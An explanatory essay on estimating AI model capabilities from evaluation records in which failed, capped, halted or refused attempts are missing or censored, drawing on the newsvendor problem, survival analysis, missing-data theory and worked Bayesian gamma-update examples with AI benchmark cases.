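# Estimating what an AI model can do when failed and refused attempts go unrecorded

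## How unmet demand resembles a failed attempt

The newsvendor problem is a standard model in operations research, the mathematical study of business decisions. A seller of newspapers, or of other goods that lose their value by evening, must decide how much to stock before knowing how many customers will come. If demand is D and stock is q, sales are the smaller of the two, min(D, q). When thirty people want a paper and the stand has twenty, the seller records twenty sales and no trace of the ten people who left without one. An estimate of demand based only on recorded sales will therefore be too low, because it omits the unmet demand on the busiest days.

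People who test AI models have a similar problem. An evaluator gives a model a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and lets it work until it succeeds or reaches a limit on time, money or computation. Here D is the effort the model would need to succeed, and q is the limit. The evaluator learns D if the model succeeds, but otherwise learns only that D is greater than q.

A newspaper seller who has sold out can see the empty stand, so they know that some demand may have gone unmet that day. An evaluator who receives only a list of successes has no comparable sign of failure, because the list would look the same after three failures or three hundred. The comparison between unmet demand and failed attempts is therefore exact for recorded failures but does not hold for unrecorded ones. Whether it fits a particular set of AI tests depends on how the testers kept their records.

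### Stock, sales and lost customers

Selling out is not a sign of bad management. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, write the seller's cost for one day as

c_o · max(q − D, 0) + c_u · max(D − q, 0),

where c_o is the cost of each unsold unit and c_u the cost of each unit of demand that the seller could not meet. A seller who knew the distribution of demand would pick the stock that covers demand with probability c_u / (c_o + c_u). Say an unsold paper costs 1 euro and a missed sale costs 3. The ratio is then 3/4, so the seller should stock enough for three days in four and expect to run short on the fourth. Even a perfectly run stand loses sight of its demand about a quarter of the time.

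Real sellers do not know the distribution of demand and have to learn it from their own records. Bayesian treatments of that learning go back to the late 1950s. According to *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (Lugosi, Markakis and Neu, 2017), early authors assumed that the seller sees demand itself, while later ones assumed, more realistically, that the seller sees only sales.

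In *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025), demand equals sales when some stock is left over, but when everything sells, demand is known only to be at least as large as the stock. Twenty sales from a stock of twenty may mean that exactly twenty people came, or that fifty did. Kumar and Mouchtaki therefore attach to each day's sales an indicator that distinguishes the two cases. Lugosi and colleagues point out that when demand comes in whole units, one well-known learning method loses its performance guarantee without such an indicator.

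The seller at the counter knows when a shelf is empty, but the sales data may not record it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *FreshRetailNet-50K*, give the example of a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 in the morning, having sold 100 units when customers wanted 200. They built a dataset of fresh-food sales with hourly stock records because the public retail datasets that forecasters commonly use, including M5, Walmart and Favorita, do not mark stockouts. A zero in those datasets may mean that nobody wanted the product or that there was none to sell.

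### Effort and limits

Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, set up the evaluation of AI agents in almost the same terms, though they take them from survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for an event to occur. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The paper counts the interactions an agent needs before an external check, such as a software test, confirms success, and each run has a limit on interactions. It records either the number needed or the limit, whichever is smaller, and flags whether the run hit the limit. If it did, the evaluator knows only that the agent needed more interactions.

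| Newspaper stand | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| One day's trading | One attempt at a task |
| Demand, D | Effort to success, D |
| Stock, q | Limit, q |
| Sales, min(D, q) | Effort spent, min(D, q) |
| Stockout indicator | Censoring flag: success, or stopped at the limit |
| Daily ledger of stock and sales | Attempt log: every attempt started, with its limit, outcome and reason for ending |

The event can be an undesirable one. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) count how many responses a language model produces to a prompt before one is unsafe. A well-behaved model may produce no unsafe response in as many samples as an evaluator can practically draw, in which case the evaluator knows only that the count exceeds the number drawn.

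The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its March 2026 post *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, lists several limits used in AI testing, including caps on turns, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), time and spending. Evaluators set these limits to control costs, as a seller does when limiting stock, and to keep results comparable. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give typical published limits of about 64,000 tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and about a million for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In their own tests they allowed 5 million and 10 million. They warn that a failure under a small budget may mean only that the budget ran out.

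The Last Ones, one of AISI's own tests, is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that the institute tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A log of failures at 10 million tokens would have been accurate, but it would have shown only that any success would take more than 10 million. A reader who concluded that the models could not do the task would have been wrong about any model that later succeeded with more tokens.

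The analogy is imperfect even when the log is complete, because demand for newspapers is always finite, whereas a model may be unable to solve a task with any amount of effort. Lotan and colleagues allow for this by setting the effort to infinity when the model would never succeed. A failure at the effort limit is consistent with either a finite or an infinite requirement. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, while the two newer models in the title solved it in every completed run, all with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that D was above what each run allowed, but not whether the model needed twice as much effort or could never have solved the network.

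Some attempts also fail before reaching the limit. An agent may submit a wrong answer and stop, or refuse the task altogether, though refusals need separate treatment. These failures establish only that the model had not succeeded by the time it stopped, and they do not imply that D > q.

The evaluator has two further advantages over the newspaper seller. A customer who walks away is gone, but an evaluator can sometimes resume a stopped run. Lotan and colleagues propose that an organisation continue some of its employees' unfinished runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to find out how much longer success would have taken. The seller also pays for all q papers, sold or not, whereas an evaluator who stops at the first success uses only the effort needed to reach it, so a generous limit adds no effort to attempts that turn out to be easy.

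### Censored and truncated records

Statisticians call an observation right-censored when it shows only that a quantity exceeds a known value. A truncated record contains less information because it omits the cases beyond the limit and any sign that they occurred. Suppose a model makes five attempts, each with a limit of 10 units of effort, and would need 2, 5, 10, 15 and 40 units to succeed.

| Effort needed | Right-censored record | Effort spent, no flag | Truncated record |
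|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | more than 10 | 10 | (no entry) |
| 40 | more than 10 | 10 | (no entry) |

The right-censored record shows three successes in five attempts. Without the flag, each of the three entries of 10 could be either a failure or a success on the last unit of effort, so the number of successes could be anywhere from two to five. The truncated record shows three successes but not the number of attempts, and a careless reader will take it to mean three out of three.

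AI evaluations differ in how well they record runs that hit a limit. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 19.3% of its agent runs ran out of budget before producing a score, so a reader can tell how much the limit cut off. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that look for bugs in code, counts unfinished runs as unsuccessful in its analysis of deadlines from 10 to 50 minutes and keeps all 300 tasks in the denominator. This keeps every failure in the count and so rules out truncation, but the success rate alone does not separate an agent that ran out of time from one that finished with a faulty program. AISI observed in its March post that some organisations report the limits they impose but that the practice was not yet consistent. An evaluator who knows that a run failed but not where it stopped cannot put a lower bound on the budget the task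 requires.

### What "capability" can mean

Evaluators use the word "capability" for at least three quantities: the chance that a model succeeds within a given budget, which benchmark scores estimate; the effort the model needs; and the longest task it can manage. The last is usually expressed as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

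Effort to success is the best default, because the other two follow from it once someone states a budget. The chance of success within q is the probability that D is at most q. Plotting that probability against q gives what AISI calls a capability curve, and a benchmark score at a fixed budget is one point on it. To find a time horizon, the evaluator uses the distribution of effort at each task length to find the length at which half the attempts would succeed within the limit. The inference does not work in reverse, because a 30% success rate at one limit does not determine the rest of the curve, and a horizon is hard to interpret without its budget. Using a stricter horizon set at 80% success, AISI found that one recent model's horizon on short cyber tasks rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

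D also varies between runs of the same model on the same task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* found that the same configuration often completed a task on some runs and ran out of budget on others. Demand likewise varies from day to day, even when the town has not changed. *Dynamic Wholesale Pricing under Censored-Demand Learning* (Deligiannis, Scarsini and Venel, 2026) treats each day's demand as a random draw from a distribution that depends on a fixed but unknown parameter, which the seller tries to learn. For the AI evaluator, the parameter describes how much effort the model tends to need, and each attempt gives one draw.

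### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian evaluator starts with probabilities for the unknown quantity, called the prior, and revises them using the record. For example, a bag holds two coins, one fair and one that lands heads only a quarter of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it once, and it lands tails.

The prior is 1/2 for each coin. The likelihood is the probability of the observed record under each possibility, which for tails is 1/2 with the fair coin and 3/4 with the other. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 1/4 and 3/8. The posterior probabilities must add up to one, so the evaluator divides each product by their sum, 5/8, to get 2/5 for the fair coin and 3/5 for the other. Updating on an attempt that hit its limit works the same way, with the probability that D is greater than q as the likelihood.

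### What "unbiased" can mean

An evaluator's conclusions can be unbiased in more than one sense. In classical statistics, an estimator (a rule that turns data into a number) is unbiased if, for every possible true value, its average over repeated samples equals that value. The Bayesian in the coin example does not meet this standard. If the Bayesian uses the posterior average to estimate the chance of heads, the estimate is 0.35 after tails and about 0.42 after heads. Because the prior pulls the estimates towards the middle, they average about 0.38 for the fair coin, well below 0.5, and about 0.37 for the other coin, well above 0.25.

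The sense of "unbiased" that suits a Bayesian evaluator is calibration on average over the prior, meaning that among all the cases in which the evaluator states a probability of 40%, the thing turns out to be true 40% of the time. In a thousand draws from the bag, about 500 bring out the fair coin, and 250 of those land tails. Of the 500 with the other coin, 375 land tails. The fair coin therefore accounts for 250 of the 625 tails, which matches the 40% in the posterior. Lotan and colleagues use "calibrated" in a related but different sense, for an upper bound on effort that holds at a chosen rate, such as 90%, across a stream of tasks.

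Bayesian calibration requires a prior that matches the mix of coins in the bag. If nine coins in ten were fair, about 86% of the tails would come from fair coins, and an evaluator who kept saying 40% would be badly off. Calibration also requires a likelihood that matches how the record was produced, and an evaluator who overlooks missing failures gets this likelihood wrong. Suppose a friend draws one of the original two coins, tosses it until it has landed heads three times, and reports only the heads. An evaluator who takes "heads, heads, heads" for the complete record will compute a probability of 8/9 that the coin is fair, but over many such draws it will be fair only half the time. An evaluator who knew the friend's rule would have stayed at 1/2, since the rule yields three heads from either coin.

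## Finding out what a record leaves out

An evaluator should find out how a record came about before calculating anything, because the record's likelihood depends on it. Four questions cover most of what the evaluator needs to know.

1. Did the testers count every attempt, including the ones that failed or crashed?
2. Did they note the limit on each attempt?
3. Did they note why each attempt ended?
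4. Who decided which attempts to keep, and had that person already seen the results?

One recent benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*, does well on all four. In it, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture. An attempt ended when the proof checker Lean accepted a proof or disproof, or when the model had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. GPT-6 Astra's other 66 attempts all reached the spending limit. Bloom had chosen the problems in advance and the paper gives results for all of them, so every failure is counted.

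The design addresses a complaint the mathematician Terence Tao made in a 2026 lecture on AI and mathematics, that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements a numerator without a denominator.

### Four kinds of record

The most informative records log every failure with its limit, as the Erdős benchmark does. They are right-censored records of D, the effort to success, and they let the evaluator lower the limit, q, afterwards. Adamczewski and Bloom had to do this because they had metered GPT-6 Astra's spending at an older model's prices, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. They recomputed every cost from the log, applied the intended limit, and struck out a third resolution that had cost $405.

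Reanalyzing existing records cannot show how a model would perform with a larger budget than any tested. Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, prove the equivalent result for sellers. Even with unlimited sales data, a seller can learn the distribution of demand only up to the largest stock they ever held. A seller who wants to meet demand on three days in four can learn the right stock only if some past stock was at least that large. To estimate performance at larger budgets, an evaluator has to assume something about the shape of the distribution.

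Other records count the failures but don't describe them. In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 groups of mathematical results and said that it had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is a success rate of about 9%. It falls to about 6% if only full solutions count, since Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put those at 63% of the 372. They add that only ten of the results come with a summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI's average of three hours of computing per result covers only the successes, so a reader cannot tell how long the model spent on the other 3,600 or so problems. Leech and colleagues compare the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but without the computing limits for the failed attempts, a reader cannot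 tell how much of the drop came from harder problems and how much from smaller budgets.

Even a rough bound on the limits would help. If OpenAI disclosed that every failed attempt had run for at least an hour, each failure would show that D was more than an hour.

A record may also list only successes but state the limit on each attempt. Suppose a company publishes the cost of each success and says it capped every attempt at $300. If most successes cost less than $50, the cap probably stopped few attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. If most cost close to $300, the cap probably stopped many attempts that would have succeeded with slightly more money. These inferences depend heavily on the assumed distribution of costs, and they miss much of what a full log would show. If the company later disclosed the number of attempts, the evaluator could subtract the successes and treat the rest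 as failures at $300.

The worst records list successes without giving the number of attempts or the limits on them. A list of published proofs, for example, shows that the model can sometimes prove such things, which may be all a reader wants to know, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

Statisticians have long sorted data in a similar way. In a 1950 paper on truncated samples in *The Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, Cohen separately treated samples where the number of unmeasured observations is unknown, where only their total is known, and where the number at each end of the range is known.

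One paper can record some failures in more detail than others. Outside the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying set-ups. They report 172 completed attempts on 56 conjectures that the model never resolved, but they do not give the budget for each attempt. The benchmark failures do have a known budget limit.

### When the evaluator can ignore how data went missing

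Some processes hide data without distorting the posterior. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions under which a Bayesian may leave the hiding process out of the likelihood. Let θ stand for what the evaluator wants to learn, such as how much effort a model tends to need, and φ for the unknown workings of the process that hides results. One condition is that the hidden results are missing at random:

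P(m | seen, hidden, φ) = P(m | seen, φ),

where m is the pattern of gaps in the record. Given the results that the evaluator can see, the chance of that pattern must be the same whatever the hidden results were. The other condition is that θ and φ are distinct. For a Bayesian this means that the prior treats them as independent, so that learning how the process works would reveal nothing about the model.

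*What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) gives a short proof. The probability of the whole record is the probability of the results multiplied by the probability of the gaps, summed over everything the hidden results might have been. If the probability of the gaps does not depend on the hidden results, it factors out of the sum and involves φ but not θ. If the priors on θ and φ are independent, averaging this factor over φ gives the same number for every θ, which cancels when the evaluator scales the posterior to add up to one.

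The bag again holds one fair coin and one that lands heads a quarter of the time. A friend draws a coin at random, tosses it once and reports nothing. If the friend forgets a third of all results regardless of outcome, silence is equally likely with either coin, and the evaluator should still give the fair coin a probability of 1/2. If the friend reports every heads result but never reports tails, silence means the coin landed tails, and the probability that it is fair falls to 2/5.

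Bayesian analysis requires the condition to hold only for the gaps that actually occurred. If a supervisor tends to halt unpromising runs but halted none in the log being analyzed, that tendency does not affect the posterior.

Seaman and colleagues warn that practitioners may take the word "ignorable" to mean they can forget that data are missing. The word refers to the process that hides the data, so an evaluator with an ignorable limit must still enter every failure in the likelihood as D > q.

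A failure at a limit is not wholly missing, since the evaluator knows that D lies somewhere above q. Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, extended the theory to such cases. Data are coarse when the record gives a set of possible values instead of a single one, as rounding and censoring both do. Call the set U. The data are coarsened at random if

P(report "D is in U" | D = d) is the same for every d in U.

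Heitjan and Rubin keep the requirement that the parameters be distinct. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability for Categorical Data*, proves that one version of coarsening at random is equivalent to what he calls fair evidence, which requires that an evaluator who is told that D is in U learn only that D is in U.

*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) uses the Monty Hall puzzle to show how evidence can be unfair. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is and never reveals it, opens door 3. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened door 2 or door 3, and would have opened door 3 only half the time. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. Because these chances differ, the condition called coarsening at random fails, and the probability that the car is behind door 2 is 2/3 rather than 1/2. Grünwald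 and Halpern show that coarsening at random holds "rather infrequently".

### Budgets, hunches and withheld results

A fixed budget is one case where the condition holds. Every attempt that needs more than q produces the report "D > q" with probability 1, however much more it needs. But the record has to include the limit. If an evaluator knows only that an attempt failed, the failure is compatible with any D but more likely when D is large, so the evaluator has to model the budgets as well.

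The parameters are distinct as long as the size of the budget carries no information about the model. But a laboratory that has already tried a model might set the budget just above what it saw the model use, and an outsider could then learn something about the model from the budget.

A budget can also change the effort a model needs. The models in the Erdős benchmark could look up how much money they had left. Because of the pricing error, GPT-6 Astra's display still showed about $140 available when it had spent $300, and Adamczewski and Bloom concede that the model might have behaved differently if it had known how much it had spent. D is therefore the effort needed under a stated limit, and results under one limit are imperfect evidence about results under another.

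When a supervisor halts a run because it looks hopeless, the decision to halt is evidence about how long the run would have taken. Suppose the supervisor does this after 4 hours, and the evaluator had thought the run equally likely to need 5 hours or 50. Suppose also that the supervisor halts 80% of 50-hour runs at that point and 20% of 5-hour runs. An evaluator who records only that the run needed more than 4 hours will leave the probability of 50 hours at 1/2, because both possibilities exceed 4. The correct probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 4/5. Treating the halt as an ordinary time limit therefore makes the model look better than it is. Scoring the run as a failure at a planned limit of 10 hours understates the model's ability, because it rules out the 1/5 probability that the model would have succeeded in another hour.

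A written rule based only on logged information, such as "halt if no test has passed after 4 hours", would avoid the problem. The evaluator would still have to include the test results in the likelihood.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who drop out of a trial. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a cancer study in which patients with high-grade tumours are more likely to drop out. An analysis that accounts for tumour grade remains sound if dropping out is unrelated to survival among patients with the same grade, but not if it also depends on something nobody recorded. Researchers generally cannot tell from the data which is the case, because they never see what happened to the patients who left. Jaeger shows that data can sometimes contradict coarsening at random when the analyst assumes a specific form for the distribution, but the test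 is only as reliable as that assumption, so an evaluator does better to ask the supervisor why the run stopped.

When someone withholds a result because it was poor, the condition fails completely. Suppose a company leaves a blank row in its log for every result it would rather not publish, so that a row is blank whenever D is above q and never otherwise. An evaluator who knows this can read each blank as a failure, although a blank alone is compatible with any D. If the company also deletes the blank rows, the evaluator no longer knows how many failures there were.

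Leaving out crashed runs can bias an estimate, even though a computer fault has nothing to do with the difficulty of a conjecture. In their further attempts on the Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom left out runs that infrastructure failures had ended before a verdict. Long runs have more time to crash, and GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took from 5 to 84 hours. If a machine had a 1% chance of crashing in each hour, a 5-hour run would finish about 95% of the time and an 84-hour run about 43%. Leaving out the crashed runs would remove mainly the long ones, including many that were heading for failure, and so overstate the success rate. If the testers kept these runs and logged the hour of each crash, the evaluator could treat the crash as a time limit set by chance, which is ignorable.

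### Which way each error runs

Leaving out failures inflates estimates of a model's ability, as GPT-6 Astra's attempts on Erdős conjectures show. The model resolved five of 68 conjectures at least once, succeeding in 14 of 20 attempts on those five, or 70%. Across all 68, it made about 200 attempts and succeeded in about 7% of them. A journalist who covered only the five solved problems could report every number correctly and still leave readers with an estimate ten times too high.

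An evaluator who treats failure as inability will underestimate a model that is tested on a tight budget. GPT-6 Astra disproved conjecture number 74 in Bloom's catalogue in all six attempts, at costs of $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. If it had worked the same way under a $100 limit, it would have succeeded in two of the six attempts, and under a $200 limit, in four. An evaluator who saw only the $100 results might conclude that the model was unable to solve the problem two times in three.

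Scoring refusals as failures also lowers the estimate of a model's ability, if ability means what the model can do when it tries. Say a model refuses four of ten hacking tasks and completes three of the other six. Scoring the refusals as failures gives 30%, which is the lowest the true figure could be. Leaving them out gives 50%, which is right only if the model would have done as well on the refused tasks as on the rest. If the model tends to refuse the most dangerous tasks, and those are also the hardest, 50% is too high, so it isn't always safe to leave refusals out.

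These errors can occur together, and they don't necessarily cancel out. A company that tests with small budgets and publishes only its successes will understate what its model could do with a larger budget and overstate how reliably the model succeeds.

### One attempt, two readings

In all the cases so far, successes have been exact observations and failures have been censored ones. This is true when estimating how much effort a model needs to succeed, but not when estimating the longest task it can complete.

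GPT-6 Astra disproved number 74 for $218. Nobody has timed a human on it, so suppose a specialist would have needed 1,000 hours. Let L be the length, in human working time, of the longest task the model can complete for $300. For simplicity, assume it completes every task up to that length and none longer.

| Outcome with a $300 limit | Effort to success, D | Longest task, L |
|---|---|---|
| Success after $218 | exactly $218 | at least 1,000 hours |
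| Failure at $300 | more than $300 | less than 1,000 hours |

The success gives only a lower bound on the length of task the model can complete. Without a failure to set an upper bound, we can't rule out that the model could also have managed a 5,000-hour problem.

A test can be too easy to show a model's limit. If a model solves every task in a suite, the evaluator knows exactly how much effort each task took, but knows only that the model's limit, L, is at least the length of the longest task. Reporting that length as the limit underestimates the model's ability by an amount the suite can't reveal. Dropping failures inflates the estimate of L instead, because every remaining observation is a lower bound and no value of L is too high to fit the record.

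The table below gives the direction of error for each cause when an evaluator takes the record at face value.

| Cause | Kind of record | Direction of error | Ignorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Failures logged with their limits | Deflates, if failure passes for inability | Yes |
| Unknown budgets | Failures counted without details | Deflates, if failure passes for inability | No |
| Run halted because it looked hopeless | Failures logged with their limits | Inflates, if the halt passes for an ordinary limit | Only if the log contains everything the supervisor went by |
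| Crashed runs left out | Failures counted without details | Inflates, if long runs crash more often | Only if the log gives the time of each crash |
| Failures dropped or poor results withheld | Successes only, with or without limits | Inflates | No |
| Refusals scored as failures | Failures counted without details | Deflates | Not in general |
| Test ceiling | Failures logged with their limits | Deflates, if the hardest task passes for the model's limit | Yes |

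## Updating on attempts that ran into a limit

If a log lists every attempt with its limit, and nobody chose the limits based on the results, a short calculation gives a posterior from the log. Let F(y) be the probability that a model succeeds within y hours of work, and let f(y) be the corresponding density, the probability of success per hour at y. An attempt that succeeds after d hours multiplies the likelihood by f(d). An attempt that reaches its limit of q hours without succeeding multiplies it by the survival probability, 1 − F(q), which is the probability that success takes more than q hours.

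*Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* gives this likelihood for a shop's sales. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) use it for language models that answer mathematics questions under a token cap. A response that reaches the cap contributes only its survival probability to the likelihood.

Suppose a model needs an average of either 5 or 20 hours to succeed at a task, and the evaluator considers the two equally likely. Suppose also that the chance of success in the next hour doesn't depend on how long a run has already lasted. The hours needed then follow an exponential distribution, F(y) = 1 − exp(−y/m), where m is the mean. The probability that a run reaches 8 hours without success is exp(−8/5), or 0.20, if the mean is 5 hours, and exp(−8/20), or 0.67, if it is 20. After one such run, the evaluator should raise the probability of the 20-hour mean from 50% to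 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.20), or 77%.

If the run had instead succeeded after 7 hours, the densities would be 0.049 for the 5-hour mean and 0.035 for the 20-hour mean, so the probability of the 20-hour mean would fall to 42%. The two runs used nearly the same amount of work but shift this probability in opposite directions, and the evaluator can tell them apart only by the censoring flag.

### A family of curves with a simple update

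An evaluator rarely has just two candidate means in mind. With a continuous range of possibilities, most choices of F lead to a posterior with no simple formula once some observations are censored. Braden and Freimer looked for the exceptions in 1991, in *Informational Dynamics of Censored Observations*. Their solution, which later writers call the newsvendor family, is

F(y) = 1 − exp(−θℓ(y)),

where θ is the unknown rate at which the model tends to succeed and ℓ is a known function that rises from zero without bound. Setting ℓ(y) = y gives the exponential distribution with mean 1/θ. Setting ℓ(y) = yᵏ gives the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success in the next hour falls as a run goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1.

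The prior for θ is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to θ^(a−1) · exp(−bθ), and updating it takes two multiplications. Here a acts like a count of successes and b like a total of effort.

- After a success at d, the likelihood factor is θ · ℓ′(d) · exp(−θℓ(d)). The slope ℓ′(d) does not involve θ, so it cancels. The product with the prior is proportional to θ^a · exp(−(b + ℓ(d))θ), a gamma distribution with a + 1 and b + ℓ(d).
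- After a failure at q, the factor is exp(−θℓ(q)). The product is proportional to θ^(a−1) · exp(−(b + ℓ(q))θ), a gamma distribution with the same a and with b + ℓ(q).

So a rises by one only after a success, while b rises by ℓ(min(D, q)) after every attempt. Deligiannis and colleagues, who build a pricing game on this update, also give the formula for predicting the next attempt:

P(D ≤ y) = 1 − (b / (b + ℓ(y)))^a.

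The evaluator needs only two numbers from the log, however long it is. Braden and Freimer warned that if none of the curves in their families was a reasonable approximation, censored data would almost surely cause modellers serious analytic and computational problems. Computers can now approximate a posterior for almost any curve, so evaluators no longer need these families, but using one lets a reader check the arithmetic by hand.

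### Five attempts

In this example, effort follows an exponential distribution and the prior has a = 2 and b = 10. A model makes five attempts at similar tasks with a limit of 8 hours each. It succeeds after 2, 5 and 7 hours and fails twice.

The three successes raise a from 2 to 5. The five attempts used 2 + 5 + 7 + 8 + 8 = 30 hours, which raises b from 10 to 40. The average of 1/θ for a gamma distribution is b / (a − 1), so the expected mean effort is 40/4, or 10 hours. The chance that the next attempt succeeds within 8 hours is 1 − (40/48)⁵, or about 60%.

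An evaluator who drops the failures keeps a = 5 but adds only the 14 hours the successes took. An evaluator who records the failures as successes at exactly 8 hours gets the right total hours but counts two successes too many.

| Treatment of the two failures | a | b | Expected mean effort | Success within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered as "more than 8 hours" | 5 | 40 | 10 hours | 60% |
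| Dropped | 5 | 24 | 6 hours | 76% |
| Entered as solved at 8 hours | 7 | 40 | 6.7 hours | 72% |

Both shortcuts make the model look faster than the log supports and understate the risk that it is much slower. The correct posterior gives a 24% probability that the mean effort is above 12 hours, while each shortcut gives about 5%. A buyer planning a project around the model would care more about that difference than about the averages.

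The five attempts left the expected mean effort at 10 hours but changed the distribution around it considerably. The prior was so spread out that a few very large values pulled its average up to 10 hours, although its median was only 6. After the five attempts, the median is 8.6 hours. The predicted chance of success within 8 hours has dropped from 69% to 60%, and the 90% credible interval for the mean effort has narrowed from 2–28 hours to 4–20 hours.

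### What an evaluator learns from a failure

Starting again from the prior, a single failure at 8 hours raises b from 10 to 18 and leaves a at 2. The expected mean effort rises from 10 hours to 18, and the chance of success within 8 hours falls from 69% to 52%. The change is large because the attempt ran for 8 hours. A failure after six minutes would raise b only to 10.1 and barely change either estimate.

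Failures do not make the evaluator's estimate more precise in relative terms. Under a gamma distribution, the standard deviation of θ as a fraction of its average is 1/√a, and only successes raise a. Suppose the model fails a hundred times at 8 hours and never succeeds. Then b is 810, and the 90% range for the mean effort runs from about 170 hours to about 2,300. The evaluator now knows that the task is far harder than expected, but the top of the range is still 13 times the bottom, as it was under the prior.

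*Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* shows the same effect in the shop, where the error in the estimated demand shrinks as the expected number of days with leftover stock grows. Those are the days when the seller sees demand exactly. If a model's mean effort is 10 hours and the limit is 8, about 55% of attempts succeed, so a hundred limited attempts give about as precise an estimate of θ as 55 attempts with no limit.

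The limited attempts are also shorter, averaging 5.5 hours instead of 10, and under the exponential curve the limit reduces computing time and information by the same proportion. An hour of computing therefore gives the same amount of information about θ whatever the limit is. But this assumes that the chance of success per hour never changes, and attempts with short limits give no evidence about whether that holds in long runs.

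### More data makes the wrong methods more confident

Mishandling a few failures still distorts the estimate in a large sample, because every new batch of attempts contains the same share of failures, mishandled in the same way.

Let the true mean effort be 10 hours and the limit 8. Successful attempts then take 3.5 hours on average, since all of the slow ones are missing from the group:

10 − 8 · e^(−0.8) / (1 − e^(−0.8)) ≈ 3.5.

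An evaluator who drops the failures will end up with an estimate of 3.5 hours. One who treats each failure as a success at the limit will end up with the average time spent per attempt, which is 10 · (1 − e^(−0.8)), or 5.5 hours. The correct method is to divide that average by the fraction of attempts that succeed, 55%, which gives the true value of 10 hours.

| Treatment of failures | Mean effort after about 1,000 attempts, with 95% range | Predicted success within 8 hours |
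|---|---|---|
| Entered as "more than 8 hours" | 10.0 hours (9.2 to 10.9) | 55% |
| Dropped | 3.5 hours (3.2 to 3.8) | 90% |
| Entered as solved at 8 hours | 5.5 hours (5.2 to 5.9) | 77% |

The wrong posteriors were wide enough to include the true value after five attempts, but after a thousand they exclude it. An evaluator who still has the full log can catch the mistake by comparing the predicted 90% success rate with the 55% of attempts that succeeded. If the failures were never recorded, the evaluator can't make that comparison and has to change the likelihood.

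Raising the limit would help in cases where running more attempts does not. With a 30-hour limit, only one attempt in twenty still fails, so dropping the failures gives an estimate of 8.4 hours and treating them as solved gives 9.5.

Lotan and colleagues predict, before each task, an upper bound on the number of interactions an AI agent will need, and then check how often the agent exceeds it. Counting every stopped run as having exceeded the bound makes later bounds needlessly high, while ignoring the overruns that nobody saw makes them too low. To correct for this, they weight each overrun they see by how likely the run was to be allowed to continue as far as the bound. If that chance was one in four, the overrun counts as four. This method doesn't assume any curve for effort, but the organisation has to know those chances, so it has to use its own lottery to decide which runs to continue.

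### Attempts that end in a wrong answer

Many attempts stop before the limit because the model submits something incorrect. Jiang and colleagues treat an incorrect submission as a separate way for an attempt to end, using a method medical statisticians call competing risks. At any budget, an attempt has finished correctly, finished incorrectly, or not finished, and the three probabilities add up to one.

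In one of their examples, the task is to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. On one try, the small model Qwen3-8B found the right answer, 97, in 1,478 tokens. On another, it made an arithmetic error and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. On a third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token cap, so nobody knows whether it would have found the answer.

With constant rates the gamma update extends easily to this case. Let θ be the rate of right answers and ω the rate of wrong ones, with independent priors. For the purpose of learning θ, a wrong answer after w hours counts like a limit at w. It adds w to b and nothing to a. Predicting success takes both rates, because a wrong answer ends the attempt:

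P(success within q) = θ / (θ + ω) · (1 − exp(−(θ + ω)q)).

If θ is 0.1 per hour and ω is 0.05 per hour, the model has a 47% chance of succeeding within 8 hours, compared with 55% if it never gave a wrong answer. At these rates, giving it more time could not raise its chance of success above 67%.

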